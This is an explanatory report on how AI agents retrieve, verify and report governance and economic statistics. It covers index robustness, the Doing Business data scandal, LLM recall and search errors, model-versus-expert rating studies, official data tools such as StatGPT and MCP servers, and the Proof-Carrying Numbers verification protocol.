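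The World Bank dropped three sources entirely. Two came from single governments, namely the US State Department's report on human trafficking and a French development agency's database. The third was a survey of corruption in Asia by a private firm, Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, which the World Bank dropped because the survey was meant to assess countries in depth rather than compare them. Transparency International still uses the firm's ratings in the 2025 CPI, so the two publishers apparently disagree about whether the source can be used to compare countries.

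### What the robustness checks leave open

Jiang and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the scores by recalculating the WGI 35 times, leaving out a different source each time. The results correlated with the full version at 0.96 to 1.00. The correlations were also high with equal weights (0.97 or higher) and without the political indicators (0.99). Together, these results suggest that the overall pattern across countries depends little on any one of these choices.

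A policy brief is usually about one or two countries, though, and their scores can change a lot with little effect on the correlation. Imagine 200 countries whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. If 195 scores stay the same and five change by 0.9, some up and some down, the correlation between the old and new scores is still 0.99. For those five countries, the change is almost twice Country A's margin of error. The correlation stays high because a few changes of this size matter little compared with the large gap between the best- and worst-governed countries.

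A source with narrow coverage will also pass the leave-one-out check almost automatically. The Arab Barometer covers 16 economies. If leaving it out moved all 16 scores by 0.3 and the other scores stayed the same, the correlation would still round to 1.00.

Losing a reading affects countries with few sources the most. Leaving out the highest of Country A's five readings lowers its estimate from 0.40 to 0.31. If the country had only its lowest and highest readings, 0.10 and 0.80, the same omission would lower the estimate from 0.36 to 0.07. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they stopped carrying old readings forward. The correlations stayed above 0.99, but a few countries with very limited coverage moved noticeably more than the rest.

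Correlations also can't detect a shift that affects every country equally. If every score rose by 0.2, the correlation would be exactly 1. So the 0.99 correlation for the political indicators doesn't show whether removing them changed the global trend in voice and accountability. This matters because the repression of civil society is one of the areas where V-Dem's experts most often see a decline. Leaving out one source also can't reveal a bias that the other 34 share.

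An agent could accurately write that the WGI's overall results are robust to the choice of sources and weights. It shouldn't infer from this that a particular country's score is robust, especially if few sources cover that country.

### Doing Business and manipulated data

These checks also assume that nobody has tampered with the data. The World Bank, for example, paused its Doing Business index in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities. The index ranked economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank's review, published that December, found improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. After the corrections, China ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th, and Azerbaijan ranked 28th in the 2020 edition instead of 34th.

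The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the World Bank, reported in September 2021 that the changes to China's data appeared to result from pressure by the bank's leadership. The bank's chief executive at the time of the changes disputed the findings about her role. The World Bank discontinued Doing Business the day after the report's date.

A margin of error could not have covered these changes, because it describes accidental errors and someone had chosen the changes for their effect. Published code offers only partial protection, since anyone who reran the calculation with the altered data would have got the published rank of 78 and concluded that the arithmetic was correct.

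An index with many independent sources is harder to manipulate through any one of them. If someone raised one of Country A's five converted readings by 0.5, the country's WGI estimate would rise by only 0.09. This protection fails if the publisher changes the combined data.

Doing Business is a simpler case for an agent than backsliding because the World Bank has confirmed the fault. News reports and papers from before the correction give China's rank as 78, and an agent may well find them first. The agent should report the corrected rank and mention that the World Bank has discontinued the index.

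### Three ways to report a disputed score

When experts still disagree, an agent can report the score alone, mention the dispute as well, or report a rival measure alongside the score. For the global trend in democracy, the three versions might read as follows.

| Approach | Sentence in the brief |
|---|---|
| Score alone | V-Dem's ratings show that democracy declined worldwide in the 2010s. |
| With the dispute | V-Dem's expert ratings show a modest worldwide decline in the 2010s, but researchers disagree about whether stricter experts explain part of it. |
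| With a rival measure | V-Dem's expert ratings show a modest worldwide decline in the 2010s, but ruling parties lost elections about as often as before. |

The bare version, which leaves out the dispute, is the shortest, and nobody can accuse the agent of choosing a convenient caveat. But here the omission favors V-Dem's side of an open argument. For a claim about Hungary, the bare version would be fine as long as it included the margin of error, because both sides accept that democracy in Hungary has declined.

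If an agent mentioned the dispute every time it cited a V-Dem score, readers would learn to skip the warning, and well-supported declines would look doubtful. A reasonable test for including it is whether the claim would have to change if the critics were right, which is true of "Democracy declined worldwide" but not of "Hungary has become less democratic". The test also helps to pick the right caveat. If a brief uses a WGI score to recommend a court reform, coder bias matters less than the score's lack of detail. The World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) warns that the scores are "often too coarse to guide the design of specific governance reforms".

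The agent also has to describe the dispute correctly. Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* rightly reported the criticism along with V-Dem's figures, but it told readers that Little and Meng had found that there is no global backsliding trend. They had actually written that the evidence for such a trend was too weak. An agent that copied the article's summary would overstate their criticism.

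Caveats can also be partisan. An official whose government has lost points would probably welcome a sentence about biased experts, and the opposition would prefer to leave it out. An agent should apply the same test to allies and rivals, and to gains and losses. If experts have become stricter, scores overstate declines and understate improvements, so an agent that mentions the bias only for declines is taking sides. It also shouldn't rely on its own sense of which scores look wrong, since *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) found that two language models had consistent and opposite slants when they rated democracy.

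Citing a rival measure is more useful than saying that researchers disagree, because it gives readers something concrete to compare. It takes up little more space, so it is less likely to bury the finding. But an agent can choose a rival measure for partisan reasons as easily as it can choose a caveat. Someone defending China's government could cite its perfect score on Little and Meng's index, although Little and Meng advise against using the index for single countries. A rival measure is fair only if it is valid for the same kind of claim and the sentence explains what each measure covers. Election turnover meets that standard for the global trend, provided the brief makes clear that turnover is weak evidence about censorship or the courts.

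For most country scores, the best default is for the agent to report the score with its margin of error and briefly say what it measures. The agent should mention the dispute when it could change the claim, and a rival measure is worth adding when a good one exists.

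## Scores recalled from training or found by web search

An agent can report a score and its margin of error faithfully only if it has the right score. A wrong score can come from the model's memory, from a search that led to the wrong page, or from a mistake in reading the right page. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from economic statistics, where anyone can compare the answer with an official figure.

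### How recall produces a number

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text, but the model doesn't keep the pages it learned from. When someone asks for a figure, it produces the digits that are likely to follow such a question. These are usually correct if thousands of pages repeat the figure, but if only a few pages contain it, they are often just typical of that kind of country and year. Both kinds of answer have the right format and a believable size, so a reader can't tell them apart.

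Most governance scores are rarely repeated in training text. The six WGI scores for more than 200 economies since 1996 add up to roughly 30,000 point estimates, and few web pages mention any particular one. Because the World Bank recalculated the index in 2025, a newer model's training text probably also contains two different values for Country A's 2010 score, often with no edition given, so even perfect recall would not settle which one to report. The old value is probably on more pages, because writers have had longer to copy it.

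In the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a small DeepSeek model for the UK's economic growth in each quarter of 1973. The model ran on a local computer without web access, so it had to rely on recall, and it wrote out its reasoning. It first estimated growth for the whole year at 5 to 6 percent, then divided this among the quarters, with phrases such as "let's say" and "maybe". Its final figures were 4, 3, 5 and –2 percent, which add up to 10. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives 4.9, 0.2, –0.9 and –0.4 percent. The model labelled its figures as hypothetical, but anyone who pasted only the numbers into a brief would lose the label.

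Meta's Llama 3.1, also offline, gave four different sets of figures in four runs. Its answers for the first quarter ranged from –1.5 to 0.5 percent. Asking again is therefore an easy way to expose a guess, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 hypotheses was true. In 2025 it was right 80 percent of the time, but it identified only 16.4 percent of the false hypotheses. A model that tends to answer "true" will repeat the same mistake across runs.

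A model may also contain information that ordinary questions don't bring out. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) examined models' hidden states, the internal numbers they compute while processing a prompt, and found that these can help estimate statistics for small areas from figures for larger ones. Such estimates could help fill gaps in a dataset, but even a good estimate of Country A's score can't replace the published score in a policy brief that cites the World Bank.

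### What a web search returns

Nellis and Furness put the same question to several chatbots and search tools with web access on June 4 and 5, 2025. The table shows selected answers, in percent.

| Tool | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current page | 4.9 | 0.2 | –0.9 | –0.4 | Official figures |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | –0.9 | –0.4 | Correct |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | –0.7 | –0.1 | Probably used an outdated page |
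| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | –0.9 | –0.4 | Correct |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | –0.9 | –0.4 | Used an outdated ONS page |
| Claude | – | – | – | – | Found the right page but gave no answer |
| Summary in Google's search results | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 13.2 or 3.7 | The right page was the top search result |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Gave a different answer on each run |

ChatGPT's answer is the most relevant to governance indices. It came from an ONS page whose data end in 2018. The ONS had since revised the first two quarters by 0.1 points each but left the old page online, at almost the same address as the new one. This is an error of edition, in which the publisher released the figure but has since replaced it. ChatGPT copied the old page correctly and cited it, so checking the answer against its own source can't reveal the error.

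The error was small for the UK's growth in 1973, but it could be much larger for the WGI, whose old percentile ranks and new scores both run from 0 to 100. A country whose political stability is about average for the world would have an old percentile rank near 50 and a new score in the low to mid 60s. An agent that took the first year's figure from an old page and the second year's from a new one would report an improvement of more than ten points even if nothing had changed.

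Nellis and Furness suspected that Copilot's first answer also came from an outdated page. Its figures don't match the old ONS page that ChatGPT used, so they must have come from another source. They may have come from a secondary page, such as an article or briefing that copied official figures. The UK's House of Lords website, for example, had figures for 1973 that differed from the current ones. People rarely correct such pages when publishers update their databases. Interviewed for Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis attributed most of the errors to search algorithms that selected old pages.

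The mistake in Google's summary was probably different. It apparently gave growth since the same quarter a year earlier instead of growth since the previous quarter. Compounding the four official quarterly rates gives growth of 3.7 percent between the end of 1972 and the end of 1973 (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037), which is one of the two values in the summary for the fourth quarter. Both measures of GDP growth are standard, and an article may use either without saying which.

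Similar indicators are common in official statistics. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists 20 possible sources and 11 possible measures for a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 countries. A request for a country's corruption score is similarly ambiguous. An agent could return the World Bank's control of corruption estimate, MCC's adjusted version of it, the CPI or V-Dem's political corruption index. Confusing V-Dem's index with the others is especially risky because a higher score means more corruption on V-Dem's index but less on the other three, so an agent could report the less corrupt of two countries as the more corrupt one.

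Claude failed at a later step. It opened the correct ONS page, but in the yearly view, which doesn't show quarterly figures. It then declined to answer, which was at least better than presenting a yearly figure as a quarterly one. On many data sites, the same address can show different numbers depending on which buttons the visitor has selected.

This trial covered a single question and ran most tools only once or twice, so it can't give a general error rate for any of them. The question was chosen because few websites were likely to have data from 1973. The report is still useful because it includes screenshots of the answers and, for some tools, the pages behind them, so readers can see how each wrong figure came about.

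### When the agent already has the document

One possible remedy is to give the model the right document. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the IMF tried this. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, which quotes the prompt, the IMF asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of its *World Economic Outlook*. It entered the prompt 25 times under three conditions.

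| Condition | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the *Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages presumably measure the share of individual growth rates that were correct, since with ten tables the share of entirely correct tables would have to be a multiple of 10 percent. Each table has 56 rates, covering seven countries over eight years. An accuracy of 17 percent therefore means that about ten of the 56 were right, and a user would have no way of knowing which ones.

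The test is too small to establish that loading the document made ChatGPT worse. When someone repeats a prompt in the same conversation, the model's earlier tables are still part of its input, and it may repeat them. Ten prompts in one conversation are therefore closer to one test than to ten, and the same applies to the five prompts with the document loaded. The 17 percent is the most reliable of the three results because it comes from ten separate conversations. The 14 percent does show that having the source available did not guarantee a correct answer. Kroese (2025), the IMF's chief statistician, likewise warns in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* that models can produce plausible but inaccurate figures even when users supply authoritative sources.

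The percentages don't show why ChatGPT failed even when it had the document. It may have misread the layout, since numbers in a table can be separated from their row and column labels when software converts a PDF to plain text. It might also have used the wrong table, or ignored the document and answered from recall. These causes need different remedies, and comparing the wrong values with the document can help distinguish them. A value that appears there under another year or country was probably copied from the wrong cell, while one that appears nowhere in the document more likely came from recall.

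In Tebrake's example of the second kind, ChatGPT reported a government debt ratio of 117.1 percent of GDP. The October 2024 *Outlook* listed 123.256 percent for gross debt and 97.594 percent for net debt, so ChatGPT had not just confused the two. Its figure could have come from an older edition or from no edition. Few readers would question it because it is close to the gross figure.

The format of the source also matters. A July 2026 article from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, cites a study in which retrieval was 90.7 percent accurate for well-structured policy text and 85.6 percent accurate for a less structured collection. Tebrake and colleagues suggest that users can get better results by asking first about the general subject, then about a particular dataset, and only then about the figures. In the longer term, they propose having the model write a database query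 and the database supply the figures.

### How far newer models have improved

The IMF's test probably used models from 2025, since Tebrake was already showing examples of such errors that May. Tools have changed quickly since then. When Nellis and Furness checked Google again in September 2025, its chatbot and search summary no longer contradicted each other.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) gives stronger evidence of progress. It tested an agent with web search on economic indicators, including GDP, industrial production and consumer prices, before and after their official release. For March consumer price inflation, the agent's answers clustered around 2.6 percent before the release and moved to the official 3.3 percent after it. The agent reliably found official values within hours of publication and gave them in the requested format. An accuracy of 17 percent is therefore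 no longer a fair estimate of how well an agent with search can report a well-known statistic.

This was an easy case for search, however. On the day of a release, news sites and official pages all show the same new number, and the test also specified each indicator's unit and expected scale. A request for Country A's control of corruption in 2010 is harder, because the pages that mention it come from many years, most of them predate the recalculation, and the official who asks may not say which scale or edition to use. A current agent is probably good at finding the newest score of a well-known index. It is more likely to use the wrong edition for earlier years' scores, which it needs whenever a brief describes a trend. No study has measured this for governance indices.

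Tests on old data can also make a model look better than it is. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in two ways. When prompts told ChatGPT to forecast as if from a past date, it did about as well as existing methods. Forecasts collected in real time were "largely inaccurate and stale". The difference probably arose because the model had learned what happened after the past dates. Similarly, if a test uses governance scores for years before a model's training ended, an agent might recall the right score, and the tester would wrongly credit its search.

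### Sources that the publisher has replaced

To avoid reporting a score from an outdated edition of an index, an agent has to notice that its source is no longer current. The closest evidence on this is a 2025 study, described by the OECD, in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. Journals had withdrawn these articles because of errors or misconduct, but none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

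The thirty assessments of each article are not independent tests. But even if each article counts only once, finding no mentions of a retraction across 217 articles suggests that ChatGPT would mention it for fewer than about 1.4 percent of such articles. This result applies to requests for an assessment, and ChatGPT might do better if asked directly whether an article is still valid.

The OECD suggests that the same could happen with a statistical series that its publisher has replaced. This case is harder for an agent to catch in that journals normally mark retracted articles, while an old spreadsheet of WGI scores looks just as it did on the day someone downloaded it. However, a search for the index may make the problem easier to catch by bringing up the new edition next to the old one. The agent would then have two different values for the same country and year, a clear sign that something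 needs checking. The danger is greatest when the agent stops at the first page with a suitable number.

### When a model supplies its own rating

If an agent can't find a score, it may produce one from its general impression of the country. The result would look like a V-Dem rating, although no V-Dem expert gave it. Weidmann and colleagues tested how close such ratings come to the experts' ratings. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 V-Dem's questions and answer scales for 54 features of a political system and asked for numerical ratings of 171 countries in 2023. V-Dem released its 2023 data after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have recalled the answers.

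For each country, the researchers correlated a model's 54 ratings with the experts' ratings. The correlation averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama, so the models distinguished a country's strengths from its weaknesses fairly well. As in the WGI's robustness checks, though, a correlation can't show whether the model's ratings were higher or lower overall than the experts'.

GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.28 below the experts', and Llama's were 0.5 above. Many of V-Dem's scales have only four or five levels, so a gap of half a level is substantial. GPT-4o's ratings were lower than the experts' for about 80 percent of countries, and Llama's were higher for 97 percent. Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences rather than errors because nobody knows the true values.

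The gaps between the models' ratings and V-Dem's published values were largest where V-Dem's experts disagreed. For Switzerland and Denmark, the standard deviation of the experts' ratings was about 0.25, and both models came close to the published values. For Rwanda and Libya, it was about 1.25. In countries like these, GPT-4o gave markedly lower ratings than the experts, and Llama gave markedly higher ones. Experts disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries, which are also the ones an aid ministry is most likely to ask about.

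Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the typical difference from expert ratings to about 0.1, mostly because the models' differences had opposite signs (–0.28 and 0.5, with a midpoint of 0.11). Averaging would not correct the error if both models were too pessimistic. To know whether averaging would help, a user would first have to compare each model's ratings with expert ratings, and anyone who has the expert ratings can simply report those.

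In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the exercise in *JEV versus LLMs* with newer models and 53 of the features. The average correlation was 0.63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 0.59 for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The highest, 0.68, came from JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. GPT-4o's result, recalculated on the same features, matched GPT-6 Luna's at 0.63.

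Denney and DiGiuseppe caution that the new models may have an unfair advantage because V-Dem's ratings for 2023 were public before the models were trained, so some of the agreement could be recall of the published values. Yet GPT-6 Luna did no better than GPT-4o, which had no chance to learn those ratings. Evidently GPT-6 Luna could not reproduce V-Dem's table on request, even if it had seen the table in training. OpenAI's strongest models might get closer, since GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost model and the prompt asked for a number without an explanation.

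All the models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year, perhaps because they mainly reproduce a country's long-standing reputation. This is a serious weakness for policy work, where the question is often whether a recent reform or a new government has made a difference.

Recall and general knowledge are hard to separate even in a careful study. In another of their tests, Denney and DiGiuseppe had JEV place European parties on a left–right scale and compared the results with scores calculated from the parties' manifestos. The correlation was 0.62 for parties that a well-known expert survey had also placed, and 0.47 for the rest. Recall of the survey could explain the difference, but most of the remaining cases were in countries that the survey hadn't covered that year, and JEV may have had less information about those countries.

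A model's confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. When GPT-6 Luna compared the same parties, 74 percent of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Its scale agreed well with the experts' (average correlation 0.84), but not well enough to justify being nearly certain so often.

### Whether models rate more generously than experts

Llama's high ratings of democracy may be part of a wider tendency among models to rate generously. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, found that models were also generous when they assessed the IMF's own reports on its member countries. Economists and several GPT models, up to GPT-5, rated how well these reports covered the links between the financial sector and the wider economy, on a scale from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.1. The sample had 543 reports from 2016 to 2024, without the two main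 pandemic years. The models received the full text of each report, so their ratings depended mostly on judgment rather than recall or search.

The models' ratings were higher on average than the economists' and varied less. The newer models' ratings were higher mainly because these models rarely gave low ratings. They did not give top ratings too readily, and OpenAI's o1 gave the very highest ratings less often than the economists did. GPT-4.1 came closest to the economists' spread of ratings. Using newer models and adding examples of the economists' high and low ratings to the prompt improved the match, but the models still tended to give higher ratings than the economists.

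The headline accuracy of 71 to 75 percent for the newer models in 2024 is the share of cases in which a model and the economists both gave a high rating or both gave a low one. Ganum and Atashbar counted a rating of 3 or more as high and anything below as low. A model that gave a 3.0 was therefore accurate if the economists gave a 4.0, but not if they gave a 2.9. Exact agreement on the overall rating was between 0 and 5 percent, although the newer models were within half a point in 66 to 74 percent of cases.

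The 75 percent accuracy of o1 for 2024 also looks less impressive next to a model that rates every report as high. The results imply that the economists rated roughly 55 percent of the reports as high, so such a model would have been about 55 percent accurate. Of the reports that o1 rated as high, the economists rated 29 percent as low, and these are the ones a reviewer would most want to catch.

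The models' ratings also differed less between groups of countries than the economists' did. The economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points below those on advanced economies, while the gap in GPT-5's ratings was 0.41. If the same happened with governance ratings, a model would score weak and strong performers closer together than experts do.

Ganum and Atashbar suggest several causes but don't test which is right. The training text may be mostly positive or neutral in tone, and training a model to be helpful may discourage it from being critical. Economists may also compare reports with one another, while the model sees one at a time. Models may also give credit for the mere mention of a subject. When asked whether a report covered financial policies outside a given list, the models often answered yes because the report mentioned something like financial technology or deposit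 insurance, but the economists wanted a substantive discussion. A model that reads about Country A's new anti-corruption agency might similarly treat the agency's existence as evidence that it works.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which gave higher ratings than the experts on IMF reports but lower ratings on democracy. An agent's ratings therefore don't always need lowering, and a correction based on one of these tasks could make GPT-4o's ratings worse on the other.

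## Fetching scores from official databases and checking them on display

To prevent misreported statistics, the IMF's statistics department and the software company EPAM built StatGPT, in which the language model writes a structured query and an official database supplies the figure. Tebrake and colleagues write that users get the exact published figure "every time", whereas ChatGPT got most figures wrong in the IMF's test.

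### From a question to a query

The StatGPT code repository includes *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for coding assistants that lists the program's six steps for answering a data question. If an official asks for Country A's corruption score in 2024, StatGPT first puts the question into a standard form, then extracts the country and year. It searches for matching indicators by keyword and meaning, chooses a dataset that contains one of them, and checks that the dataset has a value for Country A in 2024. Finally, it sends a query in SDMX, a standard format for exchanging official statistics, and formats the result.

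The last step is reliable because a database returns whatever value it holds for the codes in the query. The earlier steps depend on search results and the model's judgment. If StatGPT picks the wrong indicator, the database returns a real published figure for the wrong measure. Tebrake promised "no hallucinations" on the grounds that the query runs against a database, which prevents invented figures but not wrong choices. StatGPT's main agent can also search publications and the web, where the same safeguard doesn't apply.

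EPAM describes StatGPT as a tool for economic and financial data. For a corruption score, an agent would more likely use one of two servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The World Bank runs one for Data360, its platform for development data, and Google runs the other for Data Commons, its collection of public datasets.

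The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* recommends three calls to fetch a single figure. The agent first searches for "control of corruption" and names Country A. The server returns candidate indicators, the latest data for each and whether they cover the country. The second call lists the available years and breakdowns. The third sends the codes for the database, indicator and country, and returns the value. The documentation tells agents to take these codes from the search results and never guess them, because a guessed code could belong to another series.

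Data Commons reduces this to two tools, one that searches for indicators and one that fetches observations. An agent with access to these tools may not use them. The Data Commons documentation advises users of Google's command-line agent to write "Use Data Commons tools" in their request, since the agent may otherwise run an ordinary web search.

### What comes back with the value

The WGI dataset stores each estimate and its standard error in separate series. DBnomics' *Worldwide Governance Indicators*, the data-sharing site's September 2023 copy of the dataset, has six series for control of corruption alone. The values for Country A below are invented and continue the earlier example.

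| Series code | Content | Country A |
|---|---|---|
| CC.EST | Estimate | 0.40 |
| CC.STD.ERR | Standard error | 0.30 |
| CC.NO.SRC | Number of sources | 5 |
| CC.PER.RNK | Percentile rank | 66 |
| CC.PER.RNK.LOWER | Lower end of the rank's 90 percent range | 46 |
| CC.PER.RNK.UPPER | Upper end of the rank's 90 percent range | 81 |

An agent that requests CC.EST gets only 0.40. To report the margin, it must also request CC.STD.ERR, but the World Bank's recommended workflow for Data360 doesn't include that step. According to the documentation, which mentions neither a standard error nor an edition among the "essential columns", the server trims each response to those columns. An agent can get an indicator's definition, method and known limitations by making a separate call to a metadata tool.

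Data Commons returns more context. According to its API documentation, each observation comes with the variable, place, unit, measurement method, source, date and value. Observations have no standard error field, so a margin of error could appear only as a separate variable. They have no edition field either, though the source field might help an agent identify the edition. The API also returns every series that matches a request, so when two sources measure the same variable, the agent has to choose between them.

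An unofficial Data360 server listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, returns even less. By default it gives only the country, year and value, to cut the text the model has to process by about 75 percent. Its instructions tell the model to sort the countries from highest to lowest and add rank numbers. An agent that follows them will rank countries by their point estimates even where their ranges overlap. The World Bank's own server also has a ranking tool, and its documentation recommends using that tool instead of a plain data request where possible.

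A live connection solves much of the problem of outdated pages. The Data360 server fetches observations from the platform on each request and keeps no copy, so an agent should normally get the current edition. The brief should still name the edition, because the same query may later return a revised score.

### When the query selects the wrong series

All six series in the table have "Control of Corruption" in their names. If an agent picks CC.STD.ERR by mistake, it will report that Country A scored 0.30, which is believable on a scale from –2.5 to 2.5. Nothing will signal the error, because the query runs successfully and returns an official number.

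Neither StatGPT nor the two servers appear to have a published accuracy rate. EPAM reports that more than 100 representatives of statistical organizations evaluated StatGPT 2.0 on eight datasets, but not how often it was right. The developer page for the World Bank's server, PyPI's *Data360 MCP Server*, advertises retrieval "without hallucinating". Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, says more cautiously that Google's server reduces hallucinations, and the Data Commons documentation tells users to double-check responses. Since these are all claims about design, the best available guide to how often the tools' general approach fails is a pair of 2026 benchmarks that tested it on other official statistics.

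Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from the database of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. One question asked for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Each question named the dataset, so the model only had to select the right data within it and do any calculation needed. An answer counted as correct only if the dataset, filters, format, values and unit were all right. Necula ran every question three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

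| What the model received | Correct | Ran but wrong | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25 | 46 | 19 |
| Question and metadata | 46 | 23 | 21 |
| Metadata, up to two retries with error messages | 69 | 21 | 0 |
| Metadata, up to two retries without messages | 69 | 18 | 3 |

The metadata was a short card that listed the dataset's codes and explained its units. It cut the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4, which suggests the model had mostly been guessing codes it could have looked up.

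Retries raised accuracy from 51 to 77 percent, and the error messages made no difference. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer barely changed. A program was retried only if it visibly failed, so a query for the wrong series never got a second attempt. Part of the gain from retries is specific to this test, because 15 of the 21 failures in the second row were programs that Necula's safety checker rejected for importing a forbidden module.

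The simple lookups were the questions most like a request for one country's score. With metadata and retries, the model got 36 of 42 right across the two retry conditions. The sample is small and the model's reasoning mode was turned off, so current agents may well do better.

An agent can also choose the wrong dataset. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on questions about more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands. They first trained a small search model to find the right tables. Its top five results included every table needed for 65 percent of the English questions and 56 percent of the Dutch ones. Some tables differ only in the years they cover, which makes them hard to tell apart by keyword search, much as two editions of a governance index are.

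Even when given the right tables, the best of the four models, GPT-6 Sol, selected exactly the right data for only 70 percent of questions. In English, 18 percent of its queries lacked a necessary filter, such as the right region or type of school. Across the models, 60 to 75 percent of the queries that missed a filter used a wrong code in its place, which produces a wrong number instead of an obviously incomplete answer. All four models chose wrong filters on the same 45 of 307 English questions, so an agent that asked a second model to confirm its query would often get the same mistake back.

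The benchmark's lowest figures need more care because its strictest measure also penalizes formatting. No model answered more than 12 percent of questions correctly by that measure. GPT-6 Sol gave the right number for one sector's electricity use in the town of Amstelveen but scored zero because the expected table also had columns for the region, period and sector. Depending on the run, between 17 and 53 percent of answers had exactly the right data and values but still failed a more lenient version of the test. Necula found a similar effect, with accuracy with retries and error messages at 53 percent instead of 77 in an earlier run whose instructions left parts of the output format unstated.

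A WGI query should be easier than most of these because it needs only a dimension, a type of series, a country and a year, while some Dutch tables have more than a thousand columns. The models in the Dutch test also had to write one query from one set of search results, whereas an agent connected to Data360 can search again. The agent must still choose between similar series, and Necula's metadata result suggests a simple remedy, which is to give it a short description of each series first.

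### Proof-Carrying Numbers

After the database returns the right score, the model usually has to write it into a sentence, and it can miscopy or round the number. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) of the World Bank proposed a protocol to catch these changes by comparing each number in the model's answer with the database's value just before the user sees it.

The process starts with a claim record for each value that the database returns. For Country A, it might look like this.

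| Field | Content for Country A |
|---|---|
| Claim identifier | a17 |
| Indicator | WGI control of corruption, estimate |
| Entity | Country A |
| Time | 2024 |
| Reference value (v*) | 0.40 |
| Unit | WGI scale, about –2.5 to 2.5 |
| Metadata | 2025 edition |

The model receives the record and an instruction to tag every number it takes from the data. Each tag contains the claim identifier and the value as the model wrote it, and can also specify the matching rule to apply. For example, when the model writes that Country A scored 0.40, the tag around 0.40 carries the identifier a17.

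A separate program, the verifier, finds the record with that identifier and converts the written value into the record's unit. It then compares the result, v, with the reference value. A policy states which of four comparison rules are allowed, and the number passes if it meets at least one allowed rule.

| Rule | Condition | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v* | "0.40" for 0.40 |
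| Rounded | v and v* are equal after rounding both to d decimals | "0.4" for 0.36, with d = 1 |
| Alias | v × s = v* for a permitted factor s | "57 out of 100" for a V-Dem score of 0.57, with s = 0.01 |
| Tolerance | v is within max(δ, ρ × \|v*\|) of v*, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 0.42" for 0.40, with δ = 0.05 |

In the tolerance rule, δ is a fixed allowance and ρ is a proportion of the reference value. The fixed allowance matters for the WGI because many scores are close to zero. Five percent of a score of 0.02 is 0.001, so a purely proportional rule would reject almost any rounding. Both allowances limit how far a writer may depart from the published score. They are unrelated to the margin of error, which concerns how far the published score may be from the truth.

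The interface then displays each number in one of three states. A verified number passed the check and gets a check mark, and users can point at it to see the source details. A flagged number has a tag but failed the check, so it gets a warning. A bare number has no tag and appears without any mark, so users should read it as unchecked.

Solatorio gives short proofs of several properties of this design, which follow from how the verifier works. One is soundness, which means that every verified number matches some record under the policy. The design is sound because the verifier adds a check mark only after it finds a match. Another is the fail-closed property, which means that a number stays unverified if it has no tag, its identifier doesn't exist or it fails the comparison. The design is fail-closed because numbers are unverified by default and only a successful match can change that.

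The model also can't forge a check mark by writing one into its answer, because the interface determines each number's status from the records and ignores check marks in the text. The verifier always accepts a number that the model tags correctly and that meets the policy. Making the policy stricter can only remove check marks. Publishers worried about tampering could sign the records cryptographically.

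The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* explains that a citation gives less assurance than checking the displayed score against the official database, because a model can cite a real source for a number that isn't in it. Citation audits can measure how often this happens.

### What a check mark leaves out

The soundness of a check depends entirely on its policy. Solatorio opens with a model that reports 6 percent growth for the Philippines in 2024 when the official figure was 5.7, and treats this as an error that could erode trust. Later in the paper, 6 passes as verified because the policy allows rounding to a whole number. Both judgments can be right, since a newspaper might reasonably write "6 percent" and a central bank might not. But readers see the same check mark whichever policy is used, so they need to know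 the policy to know what the mark means.

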